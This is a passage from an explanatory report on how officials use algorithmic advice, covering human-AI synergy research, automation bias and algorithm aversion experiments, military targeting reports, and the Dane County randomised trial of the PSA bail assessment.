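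Advice is most valuable when it rests on evidence separate from the decision-maker's. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A positive result from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. A court might get a similar benefit from an algorithm that uses records the judge never sees, but probably not from one that summarises the judge's own case file.

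The evidence that people neglect overlap comes mainly from outside government. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own and also gave them too little weight. The model does not include this second error, so it probably captures only some of what goes wrong. Amin and colleagues say researchers still need to measure the overlap in real settings.

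### Advice of unknown quality

In that model, the person knows how accurate the algorithm is. Officials often don't, especially if they use a chatbot for a new kind of question or the supplier has just changed the underlying model. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when someone who doesn't know an algorithm's accuracy can be sure of benefiting from its advice. They compared the person with advice to the person alone, so their result is about augmentation, but the same obstacles apply to synergy.

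They imagine a forecaster who knows how good her own predictions are and how they relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. She wants a way of using them that will reduce her expected error under every possibility she considers realistic. If she knew exactly how good the AI was, any new information in its predictions would help her. Under uncertainty, the requirement is stricter:

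Shared error < minimum quality × noise in her own forecasts

Shared error is the largest covariance a forecaster thinks possible between her errors and the AI's. Minimum quality is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, and noise is the fraction of the variance in her forecasts that comes from error. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, she can be sure of a gain as long as minimum quality is above zero. If they tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough or her own forecasts are noisy enough. Skilled forecasters therefore have the most trouble finding advice that is certain to help them.

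Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and trends, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone produces an error for both. When humans and AI predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22.

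They also tried to make the AI's errors differ more from those of human forecasters, for example by telling it to reason like a contrarian or to look for what the forecasters had missed. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and task, the contrarian instruction on the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation. Using the AI's predictions there reduced the squared error of the human forecasts by about 6%. Newer models may behave differently, but a minister's office should not assume that asking a chatbot to find what the office's analysts have overlooked will work.

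### What the experiments found

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues is the best-known summary of how often synergy occurs. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports their 370 effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

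On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination also did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effects and was not statistically different from zero.

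The relative accuracy of the person and the AI mattered more. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

A preference for one's own opinion might also produce this pattern. In the count of 1,000 cases, a judge with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 keeps her own answer in most disagreements and reaches 79.2%, just below the algorithm's 80%. If their accuracies were swapped, so that the judge alone was right in 80% of cases and the algorithm in 76%, the same habits would take her to 80.8%, above both. Her ability to recognise good advice would be unchanged, but she would reject correct advice less often because there would be fewer cases in which only the algorithm was right.

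The average is a weak guide to any particular job. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks included classifying deepfakes and forecasting demand, which are quite different from most officials' work. A field trial with child protection workers did find that the workers and the algorithm together beat either alone. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, the person received the AI's input and made the final decision, as officials do. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to rely on.

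Most of the experiments also gave participants little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the review and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice and people received this feedback, synergy tended to be positive (g = 0.3), although the estimate was compatible with no effect. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gap. The finding is still relevant to courts, where judges get no such feedback on the defendants they jail.

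The 2024 review mostly covers older kinds of AI, so its averages are best read as results for that period. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents did most of the work of finding studies and extracting results. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked the numbers extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages or sample sizes.

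By October 2026 this review included 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 effects came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination was again worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. Results were better in studies where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may have differed from the others in other ways too. The review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so the models in it are probably weaker on the whole than those officials use now. If so, judging by the count of 1,000 cases, synergy may have become harder to achieve since those experiments.

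An AI's score when working alone can also be a poor guide to how useful it is to people. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compared people working with GPT-4o and with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. GPT-4o was far better alone, but the gap shrank dramatically when people worked with the models. Participants' final answers did not simply copy the AI's, which the study attributes to skill in questioning the AI and checking for errors. An agency choosing between two products should therefore test each with its own staff.

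### Whether synergy is the right goal

Some researchers argue that the poor average matters less than it seems, because synergy is the wrong goal. For example, in the count of 1,000 cases, the judge achieves synergy with the first algorithm and is right in 81.6% of cases. With the stronger algorithm she doesn't achieve synergy, but she is right in 88.1%. An agency that had to demonstrate synergy could do so by keeping the worse algorithm, and defendants would face 65 more wrong decisions per 1,000 cases.

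Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators against making synergy a legal requirement. They see a record of synergy as only one kind of evidence that a way of working is reliable. If an algorithm never made a mistake, nobody could beat it, so synergy would be impossible, yet someone who always followed it would be completely reliable. And because researchers can measure synergy only afterwards, an official cannot use it to decide whether to trust the advice in the case in front of her.

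The extra work and delay of combining a person with an algorithm can also outweigh the gain in accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory where a skilled examiner and a voice-recognition program usually agree. Working together makes them slightly more accurate, but the examiner has to document each additional step for court, and the delays hold up investigations and hearings. The researchers propose subtracting these burdens from the gain, with each institution deciding how much extra work and delay a given improvement in accuracy is worth.

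Suppose the first algorithm is used for benefit claims, and the law would allow it to decide them alone. If a caseworker spends ten minutes on each of the 1,000 claims and reaches 81.6% accuracy, she gets 16 more right than the algorithm would have. This takes her about 167 hours, or more than ten hours for each additional correct decision. That may be a good use of her time if a mistake would leave a family without income, but a poor one if the claimant can correct it with a phone call.

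In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) want people and AI to achieve more together than either could alone, but they think accuracy is too narrow a measure of success. Their framework, developed through a series of workshops, also covers whether someone can trace who contributed what to a decision, and whether the people involved retain real control or merely approve what the software proposes. They add that policy goals are often disputed and change as people negotiate. A planner choosing between cheaper housing and a protected green space may need help understanding the trade-off more than a prediction. The framework is a guide to what designers should consider, and it does not show that systems built this way lead to better decisions.

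Synergy is still worth measuring even if nobody requires it. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press statement about the first review, Vaccaro warns that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. With the stronger algorithm, a court that looked only at the judge's improvement would miss the 19 additional errors per 1,000 cases from keeping her in charge. A court that knows about these errors may decide that having a person who can answer for the decision justifies them, or it may look for ways to help judges recognise good advice.

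## Measuring whether officials follow advice too much or too little

Experimenters ask participants for a judgement twice to find out whether they follow an algorithm's advice or would have made the same decision anyway. Each participant studies a case and gives an answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. If the answer changes, the advice is the likely reason, although some people would change their minds on a second look even without advice.

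### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the change as the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a city planner expects 40 families to need emergency housing next month. A program forecasts 60, and the planner settles on 45. The weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the program, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its forecast. The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the program had forecast 41 and the planner had moved to 43 for some other reason, the weight would be 3.

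*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in a series of experiments that people often give more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people, although other researchers had predicted the opposite. Dietvorst and colleagues did find algorithm aversion, but in participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Officials are usually in a similar position to those professionals, because they have experience of the work and an opinion of their own.

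The weight alone cannot show whether the planner made a mistake. If 45 families need housing, her weight of 0.25 was exactly right. If 60 do, she should have adopted the program's forecast, and if 35 do, she should not have moved towards it at all.

Over many months, the best weight depends on how accurate the planner and the program are. Suppose that neither tends to guess too high or too low, that their errors are unrelated, and that the planner's typical error (its standard deviation) is 10 families while the program's is 5. The weight that makes her squared error smallest is:

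10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8

With that weight, her average squared error is 20, compared with 100 if she ignores the program and about 58 if she uses her usual weight of 0.25, so she relies on the program too little. If the typical errors were reversed, with 5 for the planner and 10 for the program, the best weight would be 0.2 and her usual weight would be almost exactly right.

The average weight a planner gives to advice does not show whether the planner can tell good advice from bad, and neither does the rate at which a judge sides with an algorithm.

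### Good advice, bad advice and a human adviser

Many official decisions are yes or no, so researchers count how often people switch to the advised answer. The advice has to be correct in some cases and incorrect in others. If it were always correct, participants who followed all of it would look like excellent judges of advice, as would participants who ignored all of it if it were always incorrect.

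Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sort the results into four outcomes. The table shows them for cases in which the advice contradicts the first answer:

| | Participant switches to the advice | Participant keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is incorrect | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

These labels slightly overstate what the counts show. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who keeps a wrong answer may be confident in it rather than averse to algorithms. A participant who accepts a bad recommendation from a computer might also have accepted it from a colleague.

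In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) criticise earlier experiments on American pretrial risk scores for comparing people who saw a score with people who saw no advice. A score may change someone's mind because it is a number from an expert source, and a human expert's number might do the same. Including a group that receives advice from a human helps separate this effect from the effect of the algorithm. They also argue that a test of automation bias must include evidence that contradicts the advice, because otherwise participants have no reason to doubt it.

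Comparing software with a human adviser can show whether people follow software more readily, but not whether they follow advice too much. If participants accept 60% of bad recommendations from each source, they are no more likely to follow bad advice from software than from human experts, but they still accept far too much of it.

### Dutch school boards and the childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands that met both of their requirements. Participants acted as members of a school board who had to choose which of three new teachers would lose her job after a trial year. Ordinary citizens can sit on such boards, so the task was realistic for the public.

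For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half the participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The lowest score never went to the teacher with the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation.

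In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% of those given algorithmic scores dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those given scores from consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiments gave no evidence of automation bias. The combined sample was large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, but a smaller one could have been missed.

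Nearly nine in ten participants rejected the advice, whoever gave it. This could be healthy independence, but anyone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had good reason to follow the score. Because the teachers were imaginary, there was no right answer to compare with participants' choices, so the study can't show whether they relied on the score too little.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when it counted against one with a Dutch surname.

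This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The difference is significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not in the more common two-sided test (p = 0.083). The difference also came mostly from participants who received human advice, of whom 12.9% followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% against the Dutch one. Among those who received algorithmic advice, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The contrast between the two kinds of advice could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that algorithms made the bias worse.

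The third experiment repeated the task with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities had selected benefit claims for manual checks using a learning algorithm whose inputs included nationality, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly families with dual nationality. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

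The civil servants followed the score in 4.8% of cases when it came from an algorithm and 8.6% when it came from consultants, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also followed it less often when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than when it counted against the Dutch teacher (8.3%), so they showed no selective adherence.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal is the most plausible explanation. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of how government uses algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithmic and human advice was smaller and not statistically significant. But the civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a survey panel linked to their employer. The experiment therefore can't show that civil servants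 are generally less biased than citizens, or that the scandal's effect lasted.

### Identifying aircraft

Military experiments can use tasks with a known right answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten more aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then recommended an answer, and the participant could change their own.

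The researchers varied whether the recommendation was correct. They also told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that it was still in testing.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the probability of switching was 19% for those least familiar with AI, 29% for those moderately familiar, and 22% for those most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a little knowledge making people overconfident in the technology.

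That is plausible, but their main measure counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The participants also did little better than guessing, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%, compared with 50% for guessing). People who are nearly guessing lose little by taking advice, so a switching rate of 29% is not necessarily too high.

Kahn and colleagues distinguish good advice from bad in their comparison. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to an incorrect answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey respondents.

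Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with incorrect advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The study tentatively attributes the cadets' advantage to their training, which includes courses on working with AI, but other explanations are possible. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment should account for some of that gap, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

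Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This figure is probably much too high. About half of the advice was correct, so a 45% rate would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine-tenths of the correct advice. The total number of rounds suggests that the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it, which is not aversion.

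### Approving air strikes

The largest study of serving military personnel found that they distrusted software more than people. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

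Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the officers, especially if the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that more detailed information removed the gap, and that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

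The researchers call the result algorithmic aversion, but a lower approval rate is not necessarily an error. If a system's targets are less reliable than an intelligence officer's, a commander should be more cautious about them. Likewise, the higher approval rate when participants were given more detail is an improvement only if the detail helped them tell good targets from bad ones.

In some situations, people may give the advice hardly any weight. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a simulated remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those from an object-recognition AI, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels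 made a detectable difference to the decisions. The trainees could see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and they seem to have relied on what they saw. A caseworker reading a score for a family she has never met has much less to check it against.

### Reports from real operations

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a human signature means little when software generates thousands of targets and people approve them in seconds. He cites the Israeli army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, or more than 400 a day. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that mentions reports that many operators approved suggestions from Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds.

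The Israeli military denies that it handed these targeting decisions to software. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, trained air force operations staff and military lawyers take part in them. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

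The number of targets struck cannot settle the dispute. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, and planners may have studied some targets for months. Even a reliable record of 20-second approvals, like the wrongful arrests after face searches, would not be enough to measure automation bias.

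The experiments and the reports could both be accurate. Someone who is wary of software in a survey may still approve its recommendations quickly at work if superiors have set a quota or threshold. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's rather than a bias in the individual operator. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little to correct it.

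Real accidents have involved both too much and too little reliance on automated advice. Horowitz and Kahn describe two incidents in 2003 in which failures in Patriot missiles' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths, partly because units routinely relied on the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

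Faster targeting could also cause harm even when no one follows bad advice. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Armies have often attacked only some of the lawful targets, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack more, and he argues that AI weakens this restraint. A test of whether officers accept too many incorrect recommendations would not detect this effect, because every target in the example is correct.

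### Time pressure, habit and accountability

Survey experiments differ from official work in at least three ways that could affect how people treat advice. The most obvious is time pressure. The aircraft task included some, and participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or a worse view. The school board task had no time limit, and its first two experiments excluded anyone who finished the questionnaire in under three minutes. This makes sense in a survey because it removes inattentive people, but an overworked caseworker may behave much like them.

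Habit is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Participants in the school board experiments made one decision, and those in the aircraft experiments made ten, while a benefits officer may see thousands of recommendations from the same system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were constantly very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Checking a system that is right 99 times in 100 usually feels like a waste of effort, so an officer may gradually stop. The aircraft experiments cannot show what happens when errors are rare, because about half of their advice was wrong.

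Alon-Barkat and Busuioc offer a similar explanation for why studies of aviation and healthcare have found automation bias while theirs did not. Pilots and doctors use reliable automation every day, whereas most of the Dutch participants had little experience of algorithms in government. They expect deference could grow as officials get used to these algorithms, and they recommend experiments in which people use the same one repeatedly.

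Accountability could push officials toward or away from algorithmic advice. Two effects would encourage them to follow it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mention the theory that automation acts as a moral buffer, which makes people feel less responsible for what happens. A judge who releases a defendant against a high-risk recommendation also leaves a record that critics can use if the defendant commits a crime.

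But people also tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. An officer who worries about blame might therefore refuse a strike that software recommends, while a social worker with the same worry might follow a recommendation to investigate a family. Survey participants face no inquiry or news coverage over their decisions, so their answers probably understate these pressures.

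Simulations such as the Australian one are closer to real work because participants have to act while events unfold, but they don't reproduce the habits officials form on the job or the consequences they face. Experiments are therefore most useful for identifying mistakes that officials could make. An agency needs its own records to find out which of these mistakes its staff actually make.

### Diagnosing reliance in an agency's own records

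Most case files contain only the advice and the final decision, so an agency usually has to collect some new information first. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Record a first judgement.** In a random sample of cases, officials enter a provisional decision before the software displays its advice. The agency then stores the advice, the final decision and the time between them.
2. **Establish the right answer.** Where later events reveal it, the agency uses those. Elsewhere, experienced reviewers decide the same files without seeing the advice or the official's decision.
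3. **Count the disagreements.** For each case in which the advice contradicted the first judgement, the agency records whether the advice was right and whether the official switched.
4. **Compare groups and conditions.** Officials may accept high-risk scores more readily for one ethnic group than for another with similar files, or accept more bad advice on busy days.
5. **Compare human advice.** If colleagues or supervisors also give second opinions, the agency counts the responses to those in the same way.
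6. **Check the cases without a warning.** A sample of files that the software did not flag will show whether officials overlook problems when no alert appears. The aircraft experiments could not measure this kind of error.

Suppose two offices each review 400 files, and the advice contradicts the official's first judgement in 80 of them:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, official switched | 20 | 48 |
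| Advice right, official kept first judgement | 30 | 2 |
| Advice wrong, official switched | 3 | 27 |
| Advice wrong, official kept first judgement | 27 | 3 |

Office A under-relies on the software, rejecting 30 of 50 correct recommendations, while Office B over-relies on it, accepting 27 of 30 incorrect ones. But Office B benefited more from the advice. It gained 48 correct decisions and lost 27, a net gain of 21, while Office A gained 20 and lost 3, a net gain of 17. Office A may still have the better results if wrongly following the software does more harm than wrongly ignoring it.

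The two offices need different remedies. Officials in Office A might benefit from seeing how often they were wrong to reject the advice, while those in Office B need time and a reason to check it. Neither an overall agreement rate nor approval times would have revealed this difference, although very short approval times are a good guide to which files to review first.

Officials in Office A accepted 3 of 30 incorrect recommendations, or 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If the software is rarely wrong, even a large sample may contain too few errors to study. The agency could then run a drill with closed files whose outcomes it knows, attach incorrect recommendations to some of them, and count how many its officials catch.

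## Testing advice in a randomised trial: bail in Dane County

Asking officials for a judgement before they see the advice may change how they use it, because people can be reluctant to drop an answer they have committed to. A randomised trial avoids this by showing the advice in some cases, withholding it in others, and comparing the results. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran such a trial of the PSA at real bail hearings in Dane County.

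### How the assessment scores a record

Ben-Michael and colleagues give the PSA's full scoring rule:

| Fact | Missed-court points | New-arrest points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | 0 | 0 | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 if both a misdemeanour and a felony | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 0 | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
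| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 22 or under | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A conversion table turns the missed-court and new-arrest totals into risk scores, and four or more violence points trigger the violence flag. For example, a 21-year-old is arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. This gives him 4 missed-court points, for a score of 4, and 7 new-arrest points, for a score of 5. His 2 violence points are too few for the flag. If he were 23, his new-arrest score would be 4.

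The county's policy table also uses the type of charge and gives one of four recommendations, from a signature bond to cash bail with the strictest conditions. The researchers reduced them to two, signature bond or cash bail.

According to the Access to Justice Lab, scientists funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built the PSA. The foundation also helped to pay for the research on the trial, though the results were not favourable to the tool.

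### Even and odd case numbers

A court clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai and colleagues note that only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The two groups also had similar backgrounds.

The trial covered cases assessed between June 2017 and December 2019, according to MDRC (2023), a research organisation that later worked with the county. The county did not wait for the findings. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The results were presented in January 2024, according to *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice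 Study* (Dane County Community Justice Council, 2024).

The main statistical analyses use 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, one for each arrestee. The judge saw the PSA in 948 cases and not in the other 943. This sample is about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call their results an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final analysis. One judge decided the cases in both groups, although some reviews describe the tool's effect on "judges".

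The researchers tracked three outcomes: missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. The share of arrestees who missed a court date fell from 29% in the original data to 18% in the updated data. The error figures calculated below use the original counts, which Imai and colleagues published in full, while the estimates by Ben-Michael and colleagues use the updated data.

### What could invalidate the comparison

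The comparison depends on two assumptions. The first is that chance alone determined which cases came with advice. This assumption would be false if, for example, staff sometimes printed the PSA for an odd-numbered case because the arrestee worried them. The group without advice would then lose some of its riskiest cases, and the judge would seem to do better without the tool.

The second assumption is that the advice affects what arrestees do only by changing the judge's decision. An arrestee who doesn't know about the advice can't react to it, but hearings are public and judges explain their decisions. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing at which the presiding official said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." If hearing this made the arrestee more likely to return to court, the advice would have affected the arrestee's behaviour directly,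 which the assumption rules out.

The assumption could also fail because the analysis covers only the bail decision, while the judge could also order drug testing, monitoring or no contact with a victim. Suppose a high score led the judge to add monitoring to a signature bond, and the monitoring prevented a crime. The recorded decision would be the same with or without advice, but the outcome would differ. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave conditions other than bail to future work.

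The analysis also assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect the next. A judge who sees the printout in half of all cases might learn how the tool weighs a pending charge and apply that in the other half. The "human-alone" decisions would then be partly assisted, and the trial would understate the effect of the advice. The analysis uses only each person's first arrest, so an arrestee's earlier hearing can't influence a later one, but the judge could still learn from other people's cases. Imai and colleagues checked for such carry-over and report evidence consistent with none.

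### Why the missing outcomes cancel out

The trial still has a selective labels problem for arrestees given cash bail, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that it doesn't matter for comparing the judge with and without advice.

Let C be the proportion of cases in which the judge sets cash bail, and let q be the unknown proportion of arrestees who would offend if they had a signature bond. FN is the proportion who receive a signature bond and then offend, which the court can observe. The other would-be offenders, q − FN, received cash bail. Everyone else with cash bail is a false positive, so:

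FP = C − (q − FN) = C − q + FN

If both kinds of error count equally, the total is:

Total error = FP + FN = C − q + 2FN

The judge's decisions cannot alter q, because it describes the arrestees. Random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, so it disappears when one total is subtracted from the other:

Change in total error = change in C + 2 × change in FN

False negatives count twice because, if the cash-bail rate stays the same, removing one also removes a false positive. When one fewer person who would offend gets a signature bond, one more person who would not offend must get one instead. If a false positive has c times the weight of a false negative, the change in loss is c × (change in C) + (1 + c) × (change in FN).

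In the original counts, the judge set cash bail without advice in 238 of 943 cases (25.2%), and 211 arrestees (22.4%) committed a new crime after a signature bond. With advice, the judge set cash bail in 243 of 948 cases (25.6%), and 202 arrestees (21.3%) committed a new crime after a signature bond. The cash-bail rate rose by 0.4 percentage points and false negatives fell by 1.1, so total error for new crime fell by about 1.7 points.

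The judge's error rate without advice could be anywhere from 22%, if all 238 arrestees given cash bail would have offended, to 48%, if none would have. The trial can estimate the difference between two error rates, but not either rate itself.

### No measurable gain in accuracy

The same calculation for all three outcomes gives small changes in both directions. The last column is a rough 95% confidence interval based on the counts alone:

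| Outcome | False negatives without advice | False negatives with advice | Change in total error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 23.1% | 23.3% | +0.8 | −6.6 to +8.1 |
| New crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.7 | −9.0 to +5.5 |
| New violent crime | 3.8% | 4.6% | +2.0 | −3.0 to +7.0 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the updated data and adjusted for each arrestee's age, sex, race, record and scores. They found no statistically significant change in total error, false negatives or false positives for any of the three outcomes.

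They describe their estimates as relatively precise, and the adjustment should make them somewhat more precise than those in the table. But these intervals are wide enough to include effects that a court would care about. A reduction of three errors per hundred hearings would be worthwhile for a tool that takes a few minutes of a clerk's time, and the trial could easily have missed it.

### How often the judge overrode the tool

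The advice did affect the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues cross-tabulate them with the tool's recommendations, which staff had calculated in every case:

| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, tool agreed | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond, tool recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, tool recommended signature bond | 89 | 70 |
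| Cash bail, tool agreed | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The override rate of about a quarter comes from the second column: (162 + 70) / 948 = 24.5%. The 30% usually quoted comes from the first column, (195 + 89) / 943, where the judge hadn't seen the recommendation and so couldn't override it. The difference between the two rates, 5.6 percentage points, is an estimate of how much the advice increased agreement, and it is too large to be easily explained by chance.

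The judge also overrode the tool far more often when it recommended cash bail (162 of 335 recommendations, or 48%) than when it recommended a signature bond (70 of 613, or 11%). Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the judge was choosing the right recommendations to override.

The judge's agreement with the recommendation was 5.6 percentage points higher with the printout. If the printout only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, total error would have fallen by only 5.6 points. In the earlier table's simple comparison, a change in missed court dates or new crime would have to exceed 7 points to be statistically significant. The trial was therefore much better suited to detecting whether the judge responded to the tool than whether the response improved decisions.

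The advice also shifted decisions in opposite directions, which left the cash-bail rate nearly constant. With advice, the judge was less likely to grant a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail, and less likely to set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond. Some arrestees probably got harsher decisions because of the printout, and others more lenient ones. If the tool was right about some of these people and wrong about others, the gains and losses could cancel out.

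### Letting the tool decide alone

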